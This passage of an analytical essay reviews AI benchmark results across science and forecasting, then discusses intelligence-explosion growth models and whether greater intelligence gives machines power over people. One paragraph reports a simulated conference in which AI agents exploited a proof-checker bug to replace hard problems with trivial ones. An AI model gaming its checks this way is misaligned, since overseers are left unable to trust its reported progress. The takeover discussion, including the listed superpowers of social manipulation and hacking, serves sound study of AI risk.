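GPT-6 Astra's 50 attempts with web access cost $116, or about $2.33 each. The human comparison is less exact because no physicist sat the test. The team estimates that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. The agents therefore already exceed any individual in breadth. The small difference between the two columns suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

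The only limit visible in these results is the test's, because it can't measure how much better a system is once the system is more accurate than the answer key. With web access, GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution depends partly on a play on words. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's other answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions.

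These were what the team calls "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known methods to new cases. By October 2026, AI agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and chosen a question that is both interesting and solvable. In their experience, which they admit they can't quantify, current agents choose dull questions and are poor at switching to an easier problem when the first proves too hard. A correct number also doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing and extending published physics, reports that the remaining failures include missing arguments and faulty theoretical structure as well as algebra mistakes.

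### A record that has moved slowly

A mathematical task can be easy to check and still yield only small gains. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all its solutions in whole numbers or fractions this way, apart from a finite set of exceptions. This curve has rank 1. Nobody knows whether there is an upper limit on rank.

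Elliptic curves of high rank are extremely rare. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record reached 29 only in 2024. In 2026 Claude beat that record in days, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* credits AI with curves of rank 30 and 31. By 17 October, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026). The mathematician Andrej Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* lists all 32 points, so anyone can check the result.

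*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) attributes the whole rise in the record rank from 29 to 32 to AI-assisted searches using a technique that Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier. That is fast progress by the field's standards, but it came from applying a known method better. The results don't show whether the searchers are near a ceiling, because 32 could be close to the highest rank that exists, or ranks could have no limit. If there is no limit, a much more intelligent searcher might find a method that makes curves of rank 50 easy to find.

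### Forecasting

Forecasting tests judgement about a world that no one can reduce to rules. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems estimate the probability that certain events will happen by a given date. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both, in September 2026. No AI had won it before.

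A harder test compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Combining forecasts cancels out many individual errors, so a team is usually harder to beat than its members. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year earlier.

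Metaculus normally calculates such scores from the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose 70 per cent is the best estimate anyone could make of an event's chance from the available information. On average, a forecaster who answers 39 per cent will score about 20 points less than one who answers 70 per cent, while one who answers 65 per cent will score only about 0.6 points less. The bots' errors have therefore shrunk from large to negligible.

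A tie at this level has at least two possible explanations. Both teams may be close to the best possible forecasts, in which case no amount of intelligence would add much. Or the bots may be on their way to overtaking the professionals, as chess engines once overtook human players. The small change between spring and summer fits the first explanation slightly better, but two seasons are too few to establish it. Even a permanent tie on these questions wouldn't rule out large gains on others, such as those that require reading more documents than ten people could manage.

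### Hurricanes

The atmosphere is chaotic, which limits how far ahead weather can be forecast. Intelligence can bring forecasts closer to that limit but cannot remove it. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet found in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015) that ordinary weather forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade. By that standard an extra day is a big step, although hurricanes are a special case.

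The human standard is the official forecast of the US National Hurricane Center, where experts weigh the results of many models. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared these forecasts with those of DeepMind's model for the season up to 6 September. The model made smaller errors in predicting storms' paths, by up to 30 per cent for forecasts five days ahead, but was only about as accurate as the official forecasts in predicting storms' strength. The official forecasts don't measure unaided human skill, however, because the center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools.

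An extra day's warning of a hurricane's path might allow a city to evacuate, but there is no common unit for comparing that gain with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the limit for predicting hurricane paths is similar to the limit of about two weeks for ordinary weather, forecasts could still gain several more days, but not hundreds.

### Protein design

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so biologists want to design new proteins that bind to a chosen target. This work usually requires specialised biology models, but in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described using its general-purpose models for it. GPT-6.2 designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. UA.News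 reported that about 11 per cent of the designs bound (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

People can't design such proteins without software, so there is no useful human score, and an older specialised system, RFdiffusion, makes a better comparison. *De Novo Design of Protein Structure and Function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) reported a success rate of 19 per cent, where earlier methods had needed thousands of attempts for a few successes. The targets and tests differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the two systems, but they give no sign that general intelligence has overtaken specialised tools here.

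A success rate of 11 per cent is high enough to be useful. If each design for a target had an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The rate also has plenty of room to rise before it reaches 100 per cent, so no ceiling is visible. But binding is only an early step towards a medicine. Researchers still have to find out whether a protein is safe and does anything useful in the body, and these tests take much longer.

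### Does ease of checking explain the pattern?

| Domain | Best result | Time to check an answer | Visible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | far above every person | the length of a game | probably, in the number of draws |
| Proofs | solved a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years | about a day for the longest | none |
| Physics calculations | as accurate as world experts, and broader | minutes | only the test's |
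| Elliptic-curve ranks | record raised from 29 to 32 | short | unknown |
| World events | tied with ten professionals | weeks or months | possibly |
| Hurricane paths | up to 30 per cent better than official forecasts | days | yes, from chaos, at an unknown distance |
| Protein binding | 11 per cent of designs bound | a laboratory experiment | none |

AI's largest leads over people are in tasks that supply all the information needed to solve them and have answers a computer can check. Its leads are smaller, or hard to establish, where chance affects the outcome or the task requires an experiment. The robot trials fit this pattern, since models did better at reasoning about a task than at handling laundry.

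Elliptic curves are an exception, because the record rose by only three even though the task is self-contained and easy to check. Chess is a different kind of exception, because the conditions that let engines surpass people also brought them to the point where they can hardly improve. Quick checking therefore seems to affect how fast a system improves, while the task determines how much it can improve.

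The pattern could also be temporary. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can score millions of attempted proofs in the time a laboratory takes to test one batch of proteins, so AI would improve at mathematics first even if biology had just as much room to improve. Companies have also put a lot of effort into mathematics. If this explanation is right, forecasting and biology are where mathematics was a few years ago, and the bots were catching up in the year they gained 20 points on professional forecasters.

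Both explanations fit the results so far, but they lead to different predictions. In forecasting, researchers could give successive models the same questions and the same information, none of it from after the events. If the bots are only lagging, newer models should pull several points ahead of the professionals and keep improving. If unpredictability is the limit, scores should level off while the same models continue to improve at mathematics, and models from different companies should converge on nearly the same probabilities. Researchers could also average the forecasts of the two teams that tied. If the average beat both teams by a clear margin, each must have had information or judgement that the other lacked, and neither could have reached the limit.

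For proteins, the deciding experiment would be to improve the models while keeping the laboratory data fixed. If the success rate rose from 11 per cent towards 100, the limit would have been the models' reasoning. If it stalled until new measurements were added, the pace of experiments would limit a more intelligent machine much as it limits people.

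## Growth models and research records: does AI progress speed itself up?

AI research is special among the tasks machines are learning because a machine that gets better at it can help build a better machine. If this feedback is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up and an intelligence explosion follows. If it is weak, AI could still far exceed human ability, but only as fast as engineers, chip factories and experiments allow.

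### Chalmers's argument

I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers divides the reasoning into premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

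1. There will be AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because parents can't improve the process to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, which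 makes this premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence will grow more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence will never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

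Chalmers admits that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. He also gives a version that doesn't use the concept of intelligence, and so doesn't have to define it. This version needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. It therefore requires evidence that the two abilities are linked.

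He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. But he thinks the most likely reason for an explosion to fail is that people or machines choose not to continue.

### A simple growth model

Economists have a model of research that replaces the proportionality thesis with two numbers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software:

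growth rate of A = c × E^a / A^b

- A is the capability of AI.
- E is the research effort that goes into improving it.
- The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. If a is 0.5, it adds only 41 per cent, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If b is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once capability has doubled.
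- c is a constant.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, effort rises in proportion to capability, and the formula becomes (with a new constant):

growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b)

Growth accelerates if a is greater than b, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if a is smaller.

Chan and colleagues base their example of acceleration on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Averaged over three areas of AI research, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. With these exponents, each doubling raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The table compares this with a case in which a is 0.5 and b is 1.

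| Doubling of capability | a = 1.40, b = 1.01 | a = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 6.4 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 9 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 18 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 72 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | almost 20 years |

At the end of the first case, AI is progressing more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the second case, machines also do all the research and capability rises by the same factor of 512, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. Growth is slower still in Benthall's example, where b exceeds a by 1 and growth settles to a constant amount per year.

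The available estimates don't settle which case is right. Ho and Whitfill's ranges for the ratio of a to b in three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Progress slows if the ratio is below 1, and two of the ranges include such values. The estimated ratios may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly in the years the data come from, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on it. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and counting them would raise the ratio.

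The average value of a, 1.40, is also surprising, because economists usually assume that a is at most 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If a were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, b would be 0.72, and progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. The conclusion depends much more on the ratio than on the size of either exponent.

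### What "capability" has to mean

The model applies only if doubling A doubles the research effort that AI supplies. This is clearest if A is computational efficiency, because a company that can run the same AI researcher with half the computing power can run twice as many copies. Efficiency also has natural units, which benchmark indices lack.

Ord points out that a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion, because it adds ever more researchers without making any of them more intelligent than the first. He thinks the model may still give a lower limit on progress, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

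Existing estimates of a and b use a different quantity, training efficiency. A developer that needs less computing power to train a given model can use the computing power it saves to train a better one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

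Ord adds another quantity, the "generation time", which is how long one round of improvement takes. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the noise builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. AI also improves in steps, and a single training run can take three months or more. If there is a shortest possible step, growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity by any given date, because only a finite number of steps fit in before then.

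Generation time matters even for much more modest growth. The ninth doubling in the fast case takes about two weeks, far less than a training run, so either one run would have to produce several doublings or a model would have to keep improving without being retrained from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider the second option plausible but say that nobody knows how much a model could improve this way.

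### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) is the most detailed philosophical attack on these growth assumptions. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow rapidly through many orders of magnitude. He thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence because fast growth so often ends. For example, a 1960 model fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

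Thorstad finds very little evidence for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's paper. Chalmers mentions that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. These criticisms are sound, and one example can't show that the thesis would hold for 49 generations.

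He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the remaining fish are harder and harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He adds that this difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so it would affect machines too.

A single slow step can also hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

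He also objects that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in results such as chess and Go ratings. This objection is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one, which they think is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also argue from data on machine learning that strong growth is plausible. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, supports them in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Using the number of researchers to measure research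 effort, it finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which in the model means that a is greater than b.

Under the growth model, Thorstad's argument about ideas falls short. The drug and fish examples are evidence that b is greater than zero, but ruling out an explosion requires b to be at least as large as a.

Whether a is large enough depends partly on how much copies of an AI contribute to research. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a commenter objected that two copies of a system are not like two researchers, because people bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and find new ideas, while a company that hired engineers instead of copying her would soon run out of people as good as Ava. The commenter accepted this for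 a few copies but thought that a large company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots. If so, a would fall as the number of copies grew, and an explosion could slow down after it began.

### What Moore's law implies

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad cites the result as a warning for AI.

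The same figure can support the other side. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each one needed only about 14 per cent more research effort than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, research effort would have grown much faster than necessary, and progress would have accelerated. In the model's terms, a was about five times b.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of chip engineers. Bloom and colleagues counted all spending on research, including equipment, but a software explosion would have to happen on roughly the same hardware. Chan and colleagues note that counting labour alone gives a lower ratio. They also accept that the ratio must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach physical and computational limits.

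In reply to Bloom's finding, Genewein and colleagues argue that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. A person takes years to train, but a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. They estimate that better chips, more investment and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, getting 18 times as many AI researchers would take about 15 months.

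Chan and colleagues estimate how many human researchers' worth of AI a company could already run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that could take a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, so even the low figure of 2 million would be an enormous increase. However, the estimate covers only the thinking involved in research, not the experiments.

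### Data, resources, evaluation and time

Genewein and colleagues list several bottlenecks that could weaken the feedback, in addition to the possible barrier to forming new concepts. They don't know whether any of these would stop progress or only slow it.

Data may run short because the supply of human text grows more slowly than the models trained on it. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. AI can generate more text, but models that simply train on their own output can stop improving or get worse.

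AlphaZero avoided this by searching ahead before each move. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess, and training on these moves improved the guesses, which made the next search better. The method worked because the rules determined who had won. In AI research, the speed of a program or the loss of a model can play a similar role.

Computing power is the scarcest of the resources, because researchers need it to test their ideas. According to one analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, AI software can't improve explosively by itself if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. If researchers can instead learn from small experiments how a large model will behave, computing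 power limits progress much less. They already do this in some cases, but there is too little data to say how well it works in general.

Evaluation gets harder as systems improve, because people can no longer judge the results. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly among the others. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally started a boycott, but they could not stop the cheats. If developers had trained a new model on those scores, they would have rewarded cheating and recorded it as progress in mathematics.

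Experiments that have to run in real time slow the feedback too, and a new chip design is useful only after a factory has made the chip. More intelligent researchers might need fewer experiments, because they would choose better ones.

The loops can also reinforce each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network where progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and a richer economy funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years, meaning the point at which the equations give infinite values.

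Bottlenecks don't reverse Chan and colleagues' result as long as further tasks are automated fast enough. The result depends heavily on this condition, and they say there is no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious in their review of economic models. They conclude that automating research would speed up a transformation of the economy but might not cause one by itself. Fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically.

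Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (2025) gives a chance of about 50 per cent that better software alone would keep progress accelerating, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for making more chips. By these estimates, the feedback loop most likely to sustain acceleration is also the slowest, because it depends on building factories. The figures are rough judgements, not measurements, but they show that even researchers who take an explosion seriously are unsure that software alone would produce one.

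### Records from inside the companies

AI companies can now compare these models with their own experience. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, collect several relevant figures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

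OpenAI has said that practically all its teams use AI, and that agents that run code help train and evaluate its models. Google has reported using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Suppose the 26 per cent of Anthropic's work that AI completes used to take 26 per cent of the time and now takes none. The remaining work would take 74 per cent of the original total time, so the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. AI's help with the remaining work would raise that figure, and the time people spend checking AI's work would lower it.

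The pace of progress doesn't clearly show how much AI is helping, either. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be supplying much of the extra effort needed to keep progress at its old rate, so steady progress wouldn't prove that AI's help is small. Faster progress could have other causes. OpenAI's prediction loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, but larger training runs could explain that just as well as AI's help with research.

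AI would reach an important threshold if it could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues study this threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Drawing on their analysis, Chan and colleagues judge that AI had not reached it by September 2026 but that newer systems were probably getting close. Cunningham and colleagues want surveys and field experiments inside the leading companies to improve the estimates. For example, a company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with equal computing power, and compare what they achieve.

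### Extending the trend

Chan and colleagues also extend the recent trend in METR's time horizons. If it continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take human experts several months. Many AI research projects take no longer than that. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative, but they expect much more automation of AI research over the next few years and think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that period.

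Genewein and colleagues are less definite. They think self-improvement might taper off fairly quickly, for example because developers can't expand evaluation fast enough. They also think the resources needed to sustain it might grow too rapidly. They suggest looking for scaling laws of self-improvement to predict from early data when the gains will level off.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, so the trend is a better guide to the parts of AI research that a computer can score, such as making a program faster or lowering a model's loss. It is a weaker guide to choosing research questions and to experiments that need a large share of a company's computing power. Chandra and colleagues found that current agents choose questions badly in physics. The 2028 date is plausible if the scorable parts make up most of the work or if skill at them carries over to the rest. Otherwise, the remaining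 parts would limit the overall speed, as the last tenth does in Thorstad's example.

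## Humans, animals and institutions: does more intelligence bring more power?

Faster AI research would produce more capable machines but would not by itself give them power. The best-known argument that they would gain power compares people with other animals.

### The gorilla comparison

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do about hunting, logging and nature reserves. Bostrom used this example in a 2015 radio interview, which the writer Mike Brock quotes in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026). Bostrom attributed human power over other animals to intelligence, and concluded that machines more intelligent than people "could be very powerful relative to us".

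Carlsmith considers the same argument about chimpanzees and finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people design AI systems and can decide what to connect them to. He still thinks building agents much more intelligent than humans calls for great caution, because humans have shown how thoroughly intelligent agents can transform their surroundings.

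The example of mice shows that power doesn't rise smoothly with intelligence. Something about humans made an enormous difference. Comparing humans with other animals helps predict what machines will do only if that something is an ability machines could have.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers", tasks at which a system could outperform people by enough to matter strategically.

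| Ability | What it could bring |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | the other five abilities |
| Strategy | plans that succeed against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | people and governments that do what the system wants |
| Hacking | computers, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | new weapons, surveillance and manufacturing |
| Economic productivity | wealth, which buys influence and equipment |

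Most of these abilities bring power through other people. Wealth is useful only if someone will sell something, and manipulation is useful only if someone will obey.

### Is the link true by definition?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence, in a conversation, as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concedes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world.

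Defenders of the optimisation view can reply that the universal intelligence score tests every agent in the same environments. Stalin had an army and a secret police, so a fair comparison with a physicist would give both of them the same starting position and see who achieved more. This avoids the absurd result, but it also means the definition can establish only that a more intelligent system would do more from a given starting position, not which position it will start from.

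Patel thinks power comes mainly from holding a position with the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A president can do things that no private citizen could, however clever, because hundreds of millions of people accept the office as legitimate.

### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a rival explanation of human power in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). People with brains like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and for most of that time they had no farms, metals or writing. Their power grew enormously while their brains hardly changed. Henrich attributes this growth to cultural evolution. People copy one another, keep what works and add to it, so after many generations a group has tools and methods that no member could have invented. Often nobody in the group knows why a method works.

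One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In April 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stuck at Cooper Creek, short of food, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later found the plant and made their own flour from it. Wills wrote in his diary that he had a good appetite and enjoyed the nardoo, but that it seemed to give them no nourishment. He and Burke died within weeks. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was still alive when a rescue party arrived in September.

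Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Earl and McCleary argued in *Mystery of the Poisoned Expedition* (1994) that the men had developed beriberi, which is caused by a lack of that vitamin. The traditional preparation, which includes mixing the flour with plenty of water, makes the plant much safer. The diagnosis relies on symptoms described in old diaries, and the men were also exhausted and badly fed. But they had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, and several months of hard thinking with their lives at stake did not replace what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations.

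An experiment with apes supports Henrich's explanation more directly. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half on the same tests. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children averaged about 74 per cent and the chimpanzees about 36. Human adults are much better than apes at the physical problems too, but the children's early advantage was in learning from others.

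If this is what made humans powerful, machines may be in a good position to gain power the same way. Language models start with a large share of what people have written down, and engineers can copy whatever one system learns to all the others. Carlsmith points out that non-human agents can form groups and invent technology too. A commenter on Patel's essay argued that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's, which people can do only by persuading different individuals to work together.

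Human groups also waste much of their members' intelligence. Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online and voted on them. Kasparov could follow the public discussion, which weakens the example, but slow communication clearly limits what large groups can do.

Machines may still lack the knowledge that people have not written down. Burke's party had eaten the finished cakes without learning how to prepare them. Much of the knowledge in companies, laboratories and armies is also unwritten, and an AI system would have to learn it by working there. Henrich's account therefore makes an isolated brilliant machine seem less threatening, and a large population of machines working throughout the economy seem more so. Patel similarly expects automated firms to win through ordinary competition, rather than one AI to outwit everybody.

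### Chollet on exceptional people

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet's main claim, as quoted in the reply, is that intelligence depends on its situation. He argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago, with no books and few mental challenges, would have achieved little by modern standards. Barack and Jaegle later defended a similar position on philosophical grounds.

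Chollet notes that people with extremely high IQs mostly live ordinary lives. If the brain mattered most, he argues, they would solve problems that everyone thought impossible and take over the world. He concludes that a superhuman AI in a human's situation would not achieve much more than a clever person does.

In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that intelligence alone has seldom made individuals influential. He mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and later worked in minor clerical jobs. But Barak thinks that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate science, because science advances through the combined work of many minds.

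### What the studies of ability and success found

Research on large samples partly supports Chollet. Strenze's *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007) combined studies that tested people's intelligence when they were young and followed them into adulthood. In the best of these studies, test scores correlated at about 0.56 with education, 0.45 with occupational status and 0.23 with income.

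A correlation of 0.23 between IQ and income is modest. Someone with an IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the average and scores higher than all but about one person in 740. If income were also put on a bell curve, the best guess would place this person 0.23 × 3 = 0.69 standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 75 per cent of people. That is a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the person has in IQ.

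The link also seems to weaken near the top. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on military entrance tests. Scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer found that the typical head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17 per cent of men for cognitive ability, but hardly any of the men in that group ran a large company.

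In science, by contrast, extra ability continues to bring more achievement even among the most able. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) reviews studies of Americans who scored in the top 1 per cent in mathematics at about age 13. Within this group, those with higher scores went on to earn more doctorates and patents. Research and invention are the kind of work behind Bostrom's technology superpower, but inventors often don't control what they invent. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain as a whole grew powerful on the work of many people like him.

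### Can one species settle the matter?

Yudkowsky objects that these comparisons cover a tiny range. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and he could not have inherited a complex new mental ability that others lacked. If such an ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build the ability. People therefore share nearly all their mental machinery, so studying the differences between them can't reveal what different machinery would do.

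He adds that the same reasoning would have led to false conclusions in the past. A chimpanzee could have observed that the cleverest chimpanzees weren't building rockets and inferred that no ape-like creature would reach the Moon. No person could have worked out the game of Go alone and then beaten its masters, but AlphaGo Zero, an earlier relative of AlphaZero, did so in three days.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats the best human as the limit. The Swedish figures come from people one to three standard deviations above average, living among others much like themselves, so they can't safely be extended to a machine that thinks a thousand times faster.

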